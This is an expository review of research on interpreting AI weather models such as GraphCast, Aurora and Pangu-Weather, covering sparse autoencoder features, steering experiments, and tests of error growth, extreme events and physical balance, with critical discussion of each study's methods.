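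GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes. Each node has a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which are updated in 16 layers before a decoder turns the result into weather maps. The activations have no names or units. Researchers who studied other networks first tried to interpret activations one at a time, but many activations respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for combinations of them. Suppose a storm raises two activations by 1 each, while a heatwave raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first activation rises by 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but the sum of the two rises by 2 in a storm and doesn't change in a heatwave.

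### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe searches for a combination that matches a label, such as "cyclone". Researchers record the activations $v$ at many places and times without changing the network, label each record, and fit

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + c)$$

Here $w$ and $c$ are the fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe makes correct predictions on new data, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network might not use it.

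A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. In MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, the researchers trained one on the activations from GraphCast's eighth layer, using 40 years of reanalysis data:

$$\alpha = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

The first step turns the 512 activations into 4,096 scores and sets all but the 32 largest to zero. The second step estimates the original activations from those 32 scores. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat v$ as close to $v$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and its score in $\alpha$ measures how strongly that pattern is present at a node. Because so few features can be active at once, training favors patterns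 that tend to occur as a unit. Researchers name the features after training by looking at where and when they are active, unlike OceanCBM's concepts, which were named before training.

### Sea ice or the calendar

MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that become active over deserts in the early morning, over rainforests during the day, and along the tropical rain belt. Two others follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so they suggest that it infers the ice from other information. They add that they have shown only a correlation.

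A feature that represents only the season and the region could produce the same correlation. GraphCast's inputs include the time, the position and the incoming sunlight, as Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, describe. Suppose that ice extent follows a yearly wave with an amplitude of 5 million km², plus irregular variations with a standard deviation of 0.5 million km². The wave has a variance of 12.5 and the irregular variations have a variance of 0.25. A feature that repeated the same wave every year, with no information about the ice, would have a correlation with ice extent of

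$$\sqrt{\frac{12.5}{12.5 + 0.25}} \approx 0.99$$

To test whether the feature only tracks the time of year, researchers could subtract its average for each date and check whether the remainder follows unusual years, such as 2012, when Arctic ice shrank to a very small area in September. A match would rule out a pure calendar feature, but the feature could still track temperature, because winter air is much colder over ice than over open water and GraphCast receives the air temperature near the surface. When very cold air blows off the ice and over open water, a feature for ice should stop at the ice edge, while a feature for cold air should continue past it.

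MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles but mostly marked particular regions, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather. They judged this by eye from the 20 most active features of each network. For sea ice, the comparison should be quantitative, because a seasonal feature tied to a polar region could be mistaken for one that tracks ice. They could score the untrained network's best-matching feature against the ice record in the same way as the trained network's.

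### Cyclones and atmospheric rivers

MacMillan and Ouellette compared features with hand-labeled maps of tropical cyclones. They fitted a separate probe to each feature and measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged nodes that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags. A perfect match scores 1. The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. A score of 0.48 is far above chance, since only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone.

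That comparison shows that no single activation identifies cyclones, but it does not show that finding them requires an autoencoder. Before the TopK step, a feature's score is a weighted sum of all 512 activations, so an ordinary linear probe on all of them might identify cyclones just as well.

The gap is much smaller for atmospheric rivers, where a single activation scores 0.30. This is probably because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to water vapor, one of GraphCast's inputs. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system stalls the usual eastward movement of weather. This doesn't necessarily mean that GraphCast fails to represent blocking, because blocking is a large pattern that lasts for days, while each probe covers one node and GraphCast receives only two states six hours apart.

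The follow-up studies of 2026 mostly extend these correlations. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathai and colleagues found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the network's layers. Tracking intensity is more informative than marking a location, but a feature that measured only moisture would probably track intensity too.

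Liu and colleagues themselves studied 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, differing only in their random starting weights, and compared the features with each cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern. To measure how widely a match is spread, they converted the features' match scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and computed an effective number of features:

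$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This measure equals 4 if four features match equally well and the rest do not match at all. In the main autoencoder for the eighth layer, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity.

The large number for intensity may come from the scoring method, which scales each cyclone's intensity and each feature's activation to run from 0 to 1 and takes the median difference between them. Suppose four storms have intensities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a feature has an activation of 0.25 in all of them. The median difference is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a feature that is never active, so the feature scores $1 - 0.1/0.25 = 0.6$ even though it carries no information about which storm is stronger.

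The features also differed between autoencoders. At the eighth layer, the best position score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five training runs. The best feature scored 0.31 higher than the second-best in one run, but only 0.03 higher in another. "The cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest instead describing how the matches are distributed, which was similar in all five runs. They note, however, that this pattern may partly reflect how a cyclone's own properties vary together.

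Liu and colleagues found that in GraphCast's early layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's current position more closely than its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, it matched the later position better. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, so one would expect the forecast to form in these later layers. The researchers did not alter any features, and they state that their results establish that the features correspond to the cyclone's position, not that the model uses them.

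### Changing a feature and rerunning the forecast

A network can contain a physical concept but hardly use it. In *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026) studied a network trained on data from a neutrino telescope and found features for properties such as the brightness of an event. When they altered these features, they found that the part of the network that reconstructs direction barely uses them.

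MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on their cyclone feature by changing its activation. They ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021, multiplying the activation by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step. Larger constants gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land, except at 1.5, where it grew without limit. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly. GraphCast's forecasts of these storms therefore depend on the feature, which correlation alone could not have shown.

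They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure gradient should roughly balance the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the circling wind, $g$ gravity and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. Moderate changes to the feature altered wind and pressure together in a way that kept the balance.

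The balance is better evidence about GraphCast as a whole than about the feature, because eight more layers and the decoder process the activations after the change. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the network may have repaired the storm. This is plausible, since Beylich and colleagues found that the smaller scales of a forecast become more balanced with each additional layer.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the feature represents a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that such a feature detects only strong rotation at certain latitudes. Amplifying a rotation signal would also strengthen a hurricane. Applying the same change to a rotating storm outside the tropics, which has a cold core instead of a warm one, could help distinguish between these explanations. The feature would have to be active in that storm, because multiplying an activation of zero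 has no effect.

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) added the controls that this experiment lacked. They used the same autoencoder and chose one feature associated with convection and one with near-surface vorticity. In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, they reduced each feature to its usual level on storm-free days. This reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Doing the same with features that are active about as often but aren't associated with the storm reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa, so the effect depends on which feature is changed.

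GraphCast usually underestimates how fast such storms strengthen, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. Choosing the best amplification for each storm in hindsight reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. A forecaster would have to choose the amplification beforehand, so the table gives the median errors when the researchers set each correction using only the other six storms.

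| Correction | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Amplify the convection feature | 7.4 |
| Amplify the vorticity feature | 2.5 |
| Add the average error of the other storms | 2.3 |

The convection feature now made the forecasts worse, and the vorticity feature did about as well as a simple statistical correction that requires no access to the network's internals. Gu and Last measured all the errors against the reanalysis, which overestimates these storms' central pressures by more than 40 hPa because its grid is too coarse to resolve the eye. They also named the features based only on statistics, using the average weather at the nodes where each feature is active, and they caution that a feature labeled "convection" does not necessarily act as convection does.

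In their other experiment, Gu and Last tested features with no physical meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed that some features are tied to GraphCast's mesh. When Gu and Last rotated the weather around the globe, these features stayed at the same nodes. Removing one of them raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height by 1.5 meters, or 19%. Removing a feature tied to land, which covers a similar area, had almost no effect. Many other mesh features also mattered less than the first one.

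This is good evidence that a network can depend heavily on a feature that corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere. But the 19% may overstate how much information the feature carries. If one layer adds 5 to an activation in every forecast and a later layer subtracts 5, neither step depends on the weather, but removing the first makes the result wrong by 5. Replacing the feature with its average at each node would show how much the forecast depends on its variations.

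### A heatwave feature

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) questions how standard autoencoders score features. The score rises in a straight line once it passes a threshold, but a weather pattern may develop abruptly or level off. Cheon's version, KAN-SAE, learns a separate response curve for each feature. On a small weather transformer called SONNY, 975 of KAN-SAE's 1,024 features were usable, compared with 566 for a standard autoencoder.

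The two counts use different criteria. A standard feature counted if it ever became active, while a KAN-SAE feature counted if the numbers that define its curve were large enough. The typical KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, which is not clearly an advantage when the aim is to find features that respond to specific events. The standard autoencoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better, capturing 86.6% of the variance compared with 84.2% for the KAN-SAE.

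One KAN-SAE feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. The closest match in the standard autoencoder was centered 51° away, over the Middle East. Cheon added the heatwave feature's pattern to SONNY's activations in increasing amounts. This warmed the 24-hour forecast for Europe by up to 1.42°C on average, and by more than 3°C in parts of France, Spain and Portugal.

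This does show that the pattern affects temperature forecasts. Cheon also concludes from the nearly perfect straight-line response that the feature encodes the intensity of a heatwave on a continuous scale, but almost any pattern would give a straight line if the additions were small enough. If $h$ is the rest of the network and $d$ the added pattern,

$$h(x + \alpha d) \approx h(x) + \alpha\, \nabla h(x) \cdot d$$

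Cheon added the pattern in the last full-width layer, so very little of the network remained to make the response nonlinear or spread the warming elsewhere. The warming may therefore have stayed over western Europe because Cheon added the pattern there, but the paper does not specify where on the globe it was added. Adding a random pattern of the same size, as Gu and Last did, would show how much of the warming is specific to the feature.

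Two further claims about KAN-SAE rest on correlations alone. According to the paper's abstract, steering experiments confirmed a typhoon-tracking feature, but Cheon reports steering only the heatwave feature. The evidence for the typhoon feature is that it peaked close to Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018. Cheon also describes a "push–pull" circuit in which one early feature excites the heatwave feature and another inhibits it. Their correlations with the heatwave feature are 0.90 and −0.90 over 500 days spread across two years. Two features that follow summer and winter would correlate with it about as strongly without affecting it. Changing the early features and observing the heatwave feature would test the circuit directly.

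### Season and storms in Aurora

Aurora is a transformer with about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) fitted linear probes to the output of the model's encoder, the first stage of the network, which turns weather maps into activations. The probes distinguished land from sea with 99.9% accuracy. They also identified extreme heat and air unstable enough for thunderstorms.

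All of these questions can be answered from Aurora's inputs, which include a map of land and sea. Extreme heat is defined by a threshold on the input temperature, and the instability index is calculated from temperature and humidity at three heights. The probes therefore show that the encoder preserves this information, which an encoder with random weights might also do. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares each trained image network with an untrained copy of the same design.

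Accuracy also overstates how well the probes detect rare events. The probe for the most extreme heat was right 99.0% of the time but missed a fifth of the cases. Its published scores imply that only about 3% of the points were that hot, so a probe that never predicted such heat would have been right about 97% of the time. All the data came from two and a half days in July 2024.

Richards and Balan make the stronger claim that Aurora relies heavily on the difference between land and sea. They infer this from a 98% correlation between the probe's probabilities and its scores. But the probe calculates its probabilities from those scores, so the correlation would be high even if Aurora did not use the difference between land and sea.

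Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, studied activations from the middle of a smaller version of Aurora. They averaged the activations over the United States for each day of 2005, added two measures of their spread, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the days differed most. The main direction accounted for 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer. Activations for the 17 days with the strongest winds overlapped with those for 30 calm days and did not form a separate cluster.

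Season probably dominates because it dominates the weather. The same analysis of the input maps might give a similar picture, and Aurora also receives the date as an input. The missing storm cluster is weak evidence that Aurora has no distinct representation of storms, because averaging over a continent hides small features. Suppose a storm changes an activation by 10 across 2% of the area, while the season changes it by 2 everywhere. The storm then changes the average by 0.2, and the season changes it by 2. The analysis that found GraphCast's cyclone feature avoided this dilution by examining individual nodes. Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that their sample is small and that wind speed alone does not distinguish an organized storm from a burst of wind.

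They then used relevance propagation, which passes relevance backward from layer to layer, to explain Aurora's activations over Europe during the Great Storm of October 1987. The relevance maps followed the storm's center and fronts. In a comparison case without the storm, the maps highlighted fixed features such as the mountains of Scandinavia. To test the maps, they masked the 1% of input pixels with the highest relevance in a region covering the North Atlantic and Europe. This changed the forecast of surface pressure over Europe 3.31 times as much as masking 1% of the pixels at random.

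The ratio compares squared changes, so the typical change in pressure was only $\sqrt{3.31} \approx 1.8$ times as large. The ratio also doesn't show whether the forecast became less accurate, because it measures only how much the forecast changed.

Random masking is a weak baseline. Europe makes up about 38% of the grid cells in the region, so about 62% of the random pixels fell outside the area whose forecast the researchers measured. If only pixels inside Europe mattered, and all mattered equally, picking random pixels within Europe would already give a ratio of about $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$ without any information about the storm. Random pixels are also scattered, so the network can often fill the gaps from their neighbors, while the most relevant pixels probably lie together and leave a larger hole. A fairer comparison would mask connected patches of the same size in Europe, or the places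 with the lowest pressure or strongest wind. If relevance propagation did no better than a map of the wind, the researchers would have learned where the storm was but little about Aurora.

One storm is also too small a sample to show that the method is reliable. A method that picked out the important pixels in only half of all storms would have an even chance of passing this test. Kasteleyn and Lucic call the case a starting point and recommend testing many more kinds of weather. But they also conclude that Aurora does not rely on static geographical shortcuts, which a single storm over a single region cannot establish.

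### Do the models follow laws of their own?

Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, report that AI weather models with different designs make correlated forecast errors and represent the atmosphere in similar ways. They ask whether the models are solving different physical equations from those in conventional weather models.

Researchers can compare two networks whose activations have different meanings by checking whether both treat the same situations as similar. In workshop slides, Craig and colleagues describe a measure that compares each state's ten nearest neighbors in one network's activations with those in the other's. A score of 1 means complete agreement. Different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 against each other. GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.8 at a tropical location and 0.5 at a location in the North Atlantic in winter. For comparison,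 the slides cite scores of 0.06 to 0.22 between language models and image models.

These preliminary scores come from the last layer before each network's decoder produces the forecast. Both networks learned to predict nearly the same fields from much the same data, so two states that lead to similar forecasts should have similar activations in both. The forecasts alone could therefore explain much of the agreement. Comparing nearest neighbors in the forecast maps would give a baseline for the expected agreement.

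Craig and colleagues propose a form for the laws. In each layer, GraphCast adds a correction $v_i$ to the activations $X_i$. With many small corrections, this resembles the motion of particles:

$$X_{i+1} = X_i + v_i(X_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{dX}{ds} = v(X, s)$$

The "position" of a particle is the list of activations at one node, and $s$ is depth in the network, not time in the atmosphere. The hypothesis is that the particles move toward the minimum of a learned quantity analogous to free energy in physics.

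The equation itself is not evidence of physics, because the same notation describes most modern language models. If the free-energy hypothesis is right, the network should make large-scale changes before small-scale ones, which researchers can check. Craig and colleagues found this order in GraphCast and Aurora, although the slides label the argument for a direct path to the minimum "not rigorous".

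Beylich and colleagues, from the same group, examined the order in more detail. They converted the activations after each layer into a weather map, using the network's own decoder. Activations in different layers follow different conventions, so they first fitted a translation for each layer:

$$\tilde X_{\text{final}} \approx W_i \tilde X_i + b_i$$

GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather all refined their forecasts from large scales to small ones. Aurora and ArchesWeather reduce the resolution in the middle of the network and restore it toward the end, so their design encourages this order. GraphCast keeps the same mesh throughout, so it is better evidence that models learn this order.

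Even in GraphCast, working from coarse to fine could have an explanation other than a free-energy law. A network could learn this order simply because large patterns cause most of the forecast error, so correcting them first helps the later layers. Craig and colleagues list how the free energy depends on the activations as an open question. Until that is known, nobody can calculate a forecast from the proposed law and compare it with what the network does.

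### A simple flow with known equations

A feature in a weather model that matches no familiar quantity might represent physics that meteorologists have not yet described, but that explanation is less plausible when the model simulates a simpler fluid. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Katherine Rosenfeld and Maike Sonnewald applied a sparse autoencoder to Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They studied one of these, a two-dimensional shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

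The autoencoder produced 22,528 features, too many to inspect by eye. To choose among them, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked the features by how closely their total activity followed the enstrophy, the square of the fluid's local spin added up over the whole flow:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\, dx$$

The feature most correlated with enstrophy had a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times to see what correlations chance would produce, which gave a significance threshold of 0.30. More than 2,000 features, about 10% of the total, passed this threshold, so the test still left many candidates.

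Shuffling in time is also a lenient test. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, and shuffling turns it into a jagged series that few features could correlate with. If enstrophy and a feature's activity both fell steadily for unrelated reasons, their rank correlation would be 1. The same problem affects any search for features that follow a slow cycle, including the one that found GraphCast's sea-ice features.

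Early in the simulations, some features looked meaningful. One marked the same bands of fluid in two simulations with different viscosities. Later the resemblance disappeared, and features that had marked clear structures became patchy or moved elsewhere, even when similar vortices were present. Walrus's errors in predicting the next step were still invisible to the eye, but a breakdown by scale showed that it produced too much fine structure.

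Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not determine whether Walrus spreads its representation over many weak features in the later stages or whether their autoencoder, trained on a single layer, fails to capture it. Training autoencoders on several layers, with several sets of starting weights, would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can also intervene in the model. The paper cites *Physics Steering*, work by Fear and colleagues on controlling physical concepts inside Walrus. For a shear flow, researchers could compare the altered prediction with a simulation in which they made the corresponding change to the fluid.

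## Tests of AI weather models on unfamiliar conditions and physical constraints

An AI weather model that relies on physical mechanisms should respond correctly to weather unlike its training data, because the same mechanisms still operate there, whereas a model that relies on correlations may fail. Researchers can therefore learn about a model without explaining it, by giving it unfamiliar weather or by checking its forecasts against physical laws. These tests help to establish whether the model has learned any physics for a heat map to reveal, although they do not check the heat maps themselves.

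### Idealized disturbances

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four textbook problems. Each begins with the average weather for a season, $\bar x$, which is smoother than any state in the training data. The network $N$ would normally change this state a little at each step, so they subtracted that drift:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f$$

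The simulated atmosphere stays at $\bar x$ unless the researchers add a disturbance or a nonzero steady forcing $f$, so any change must come from what they add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents this. In all four experiments, the disturbance instead spread outward from its source, much as theory predicts.

In the first experiment, they warmed the tropical air around the longitude of Indonesia by 0.1°C per day. Nearby winds formed the pattern that Matsuno and Gill derived decades ago for steady tropical heating. Over 20 days, a chain of alternating high and low pressure extended into both hemispheres and was stronger in the northern one, where it was winter.

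The second experiment added a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific. A surface cyclone developed east of the trough and by day four was almost directly beneath it, as in a mature storm. The cyclone was much weaker in summer conditions.

In the third, they lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 meters in one area and left the wind and everything else unchanged. Outside the tropics, the wind normally blows along the contours of such a depression, so this state is far out of balance. The air first accelerated toward the low, reaching 5 meters per second after one hour and 10 after three, while turning clockwise. After six hours it was blowing nearly parallel to the contours, and the depression was only 58 meters deep. The timing is about right, because at this latitude the Earth's rotation would turn air under a steady force through 90° in about nine hours, and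 somewhat sooner if the force weakens.

The fourth experiment added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Those shallower than about 5 hPa did not develop, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. When the researchers repeated a run that had produced a hurricane, but with humidity set to zero everywhere, the system decayed instead.

The third result is the strongest evidence of learned dynamics, because the training data contain no deep depressions without any wind around them. The forecasts for one, three and six hours also came from separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather, and nothing in the training forced these to agree on the stages of a single process. The Pacific trough and the hurricane seeds are less demanding tests, because Hakim and Masanam constructed them from statistical relationships in the reanalysis. They therefore resemble the average beginning of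 a real storm, and the training data contain many of those. A model that had learned only that storms and moisture occur together would also predict that the dry hurricane decays. All the comparisons with theory are qualitative, and the researchers did not run a physical model for comparison.

### The growth of very small errors

In physical models, very small forecast errors grow much faster than large ones. The small errors begin in thunderstorms, spread outward, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Halving the error in the starting weather therefore extends the forecast by less each time. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. If errors always doubled once a day, each halving would add another day, and better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

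Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no sign of it in Pangu-Weather. In 2026 they extended the test to Aurora, FourCastNet 2, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and measured how far the winds diverged:

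$$\text{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the west–east and south–north winds, and the variance is over the five forecasts. In ICON, a physical model run on a 2.5 km grid, this difference kinetic energy grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in areas of rain. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora it grew slowly from the start. The other models showed some fast growth, spread evenly over the map like numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

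After two days, errors in all the AI models grew at about the same rate as those in ICON. This slower growth matters more for forecasts today because, as Sidik points out in *AI Meets Its Match*, measurement errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to limit forecasts.

Newer models that produce many possible forecasts do better in some respects. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50 forecasts with each of four models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should. Only NeuralGCM, which is partly a physical model, reproduced the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. But its forecasts started out too similar to one another at scales of about 400 km and did not diverge quickly. Forecasts from each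 of the other three models already differed from one another at that scale by as much as a physical model's do, so the test could not show whether small differences would have grown quickly in them. All the results come from one starting date, which Selz and Craig also used.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small initial errors, because their training data leave out small, fast processes. They used the Lorenz-96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained six forecasting networks that differed only in which variables they received and how far apart in time the data were. The networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts without a butterfly effect. Those that received all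 the variables at the shortest interval showed rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. Its 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. The version that advances one hour at a time has fast error growth that resembles the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss may simply come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. The Lorenz-96 experiment gives clearer evidence, because the networks without the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest interval.

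A network can forecast better because it leaves out a real physical mechanism. It learns the average effect of thunderstorms on the larger flow without simulating the storms, so it avoids the errors that simulated storms would amplify.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backward, predicting earlier weather from later weather. On reanalysis data, these "backcasts" were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts from the same kind of network. A physical model breaks down when run backward because friction and mixing then amplify every small error. Today's weather cannot cause last week's, so a faithful heat map of a backcasting network would highlight effects, not causes. Forecast skill alone cannot show whether a network is using causes or effects.

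### Cyclones removed from the training data

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a network can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). They trained versions of FourCastNet on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed every global map that contained a cyclone of Category 3 to 5 (the three strongest categories), and for others, they removed only the maps with such storms in the North Atlantic or in the western Pacific. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

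All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Routine accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because strong cyclones occupy a tiny part of the globe. The versions trained without strong storms in only one ocean still had some skill at forecasting them there, so they had transferred what they learned from one ocean to another. A network that had only memorized where strong storms occur could not do this.

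The researchers call this transfer "translocation", and in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) they looked for it in a real forecast. In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where rainfall in the training data had never exceeded 33 mm. GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought at least as much rain, so the researchers capped the rain in those storms at 30 mm in the training data and trained GraphCast further on the edited data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, but it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

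This shows that the Dubai forecast depended on what GraphCast had learned from other places. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the edited data falsely showed that such storms never bring more than 30 mm of rain. A network that had correctly learned how moist air produces heavy rain would have had to unlearn it to fit these data. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed storms altogether.

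GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. For five storms that brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's tendency to smooth out small-scale features.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

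Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, without retraining any models, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. In 2020, heat broke these records 162,751 times, cold 32,991 times and wind 53,345 times. A single heatwave can set records in thousands of neighboring cells, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

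Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European Centre's main physical model. Over the whole year, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost all forecast ranges, and the same was true in 2018. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

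An error that grows as temperatures become more extreme does not establish a cap. Suppose a forecast captures 90% of the variance in temperature and the rest is unpredictable. If the forecasts and errors are normally distributed, days that turn out 10°C warmer than average will have been forecast, on average, to be 9°C warmer, and days 15°C warmer to be 13.5°C warmer. The shortfall grows from 1°C to 1.5°C because the researcher selected days on which the unpredictable part was large.

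The same arithmetic applies to HRES, however, and its shortfall was much smaller. HRES also did better when Zhang and colleagues compared it with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same data, and when they selected cases in which the forecasts, not the observations, broke the record. The AI models therefore do seem to extrapolate poorly. This may be true of unusual movements as well as unusual intensities. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather generally predicts cyclone tracks better than physical models do, but not rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

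Zhang and colleagues did not test probabilistic models, but expect them to have similar difficulties because these models learn from the same reanalysis. Newer models have improved in some ways, at least for cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 storms. FGN predicted the location better than the European Centre's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that they could score. However, both FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak.

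### Wind and pressure in simulated storms

Other tests check whether the parts of a forecast are consistent with each other. One is whether a cyclone's pressure and winds stay in gradient wind balance, as they did in GraphCast when researchers moderately altered the model's cyclone feature. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a broader test in which Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues evaluated Pangu-Weather and Aurora on about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025. Both models predicted the tracks well, and Aurora matched the reanalysis more closely than Pangu-Weather on intensity. But the predicted winds deviated notably from gradient wind balance, especially near the storm's center, and both models tended to make the inner core too large.

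Such a departure could arise even if a network had learned the balance perfectly. Training that penalizes squared or absolute errors favors a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. The balance, however, includes the term $v^2/r$, where $v$ is the wind speed and $r$ is the distance from the center. Suppose the wind 50 km from the center is equally likely to be 30 or 50 meters per second. The average wind is 40, which requires a force per unit mass of $40^2/50{,}000 = 0.032$ meters per second squared. The average of the forces for the two possible winds is $(30^2 + 50^2)/(2 \times 50{,}000) = 0.034$. A forecast that averages both wind and pressure would therefore be about 6% out of balance, although each possible storm is balanced. The $v^2/r$ term is largest near the center, where the Rice team found the greatest departures. If averaging is the cause, models that generate individual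 possible storms should depart less from the balance.

AI models have done better on other checks of cyclone structure. Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, report that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet reproduce a cyclone's warm core and the inflow near the surface, although their winds are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues compared each storm's strongest wind with its lowest pressure. The rank correlation was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analyses they used as a reference. FGN achieved this even though its training scores each variable and location separately, and so does not directly reward getting the relationship between wind and pressure right. But a rank correlation is a loose test, since halving every wind speed would destroy the balance between wind and pressure without changing the correlation. Chalumeau and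 colleagues also caution that the result does not show that the models have learned an explicit mechanism.

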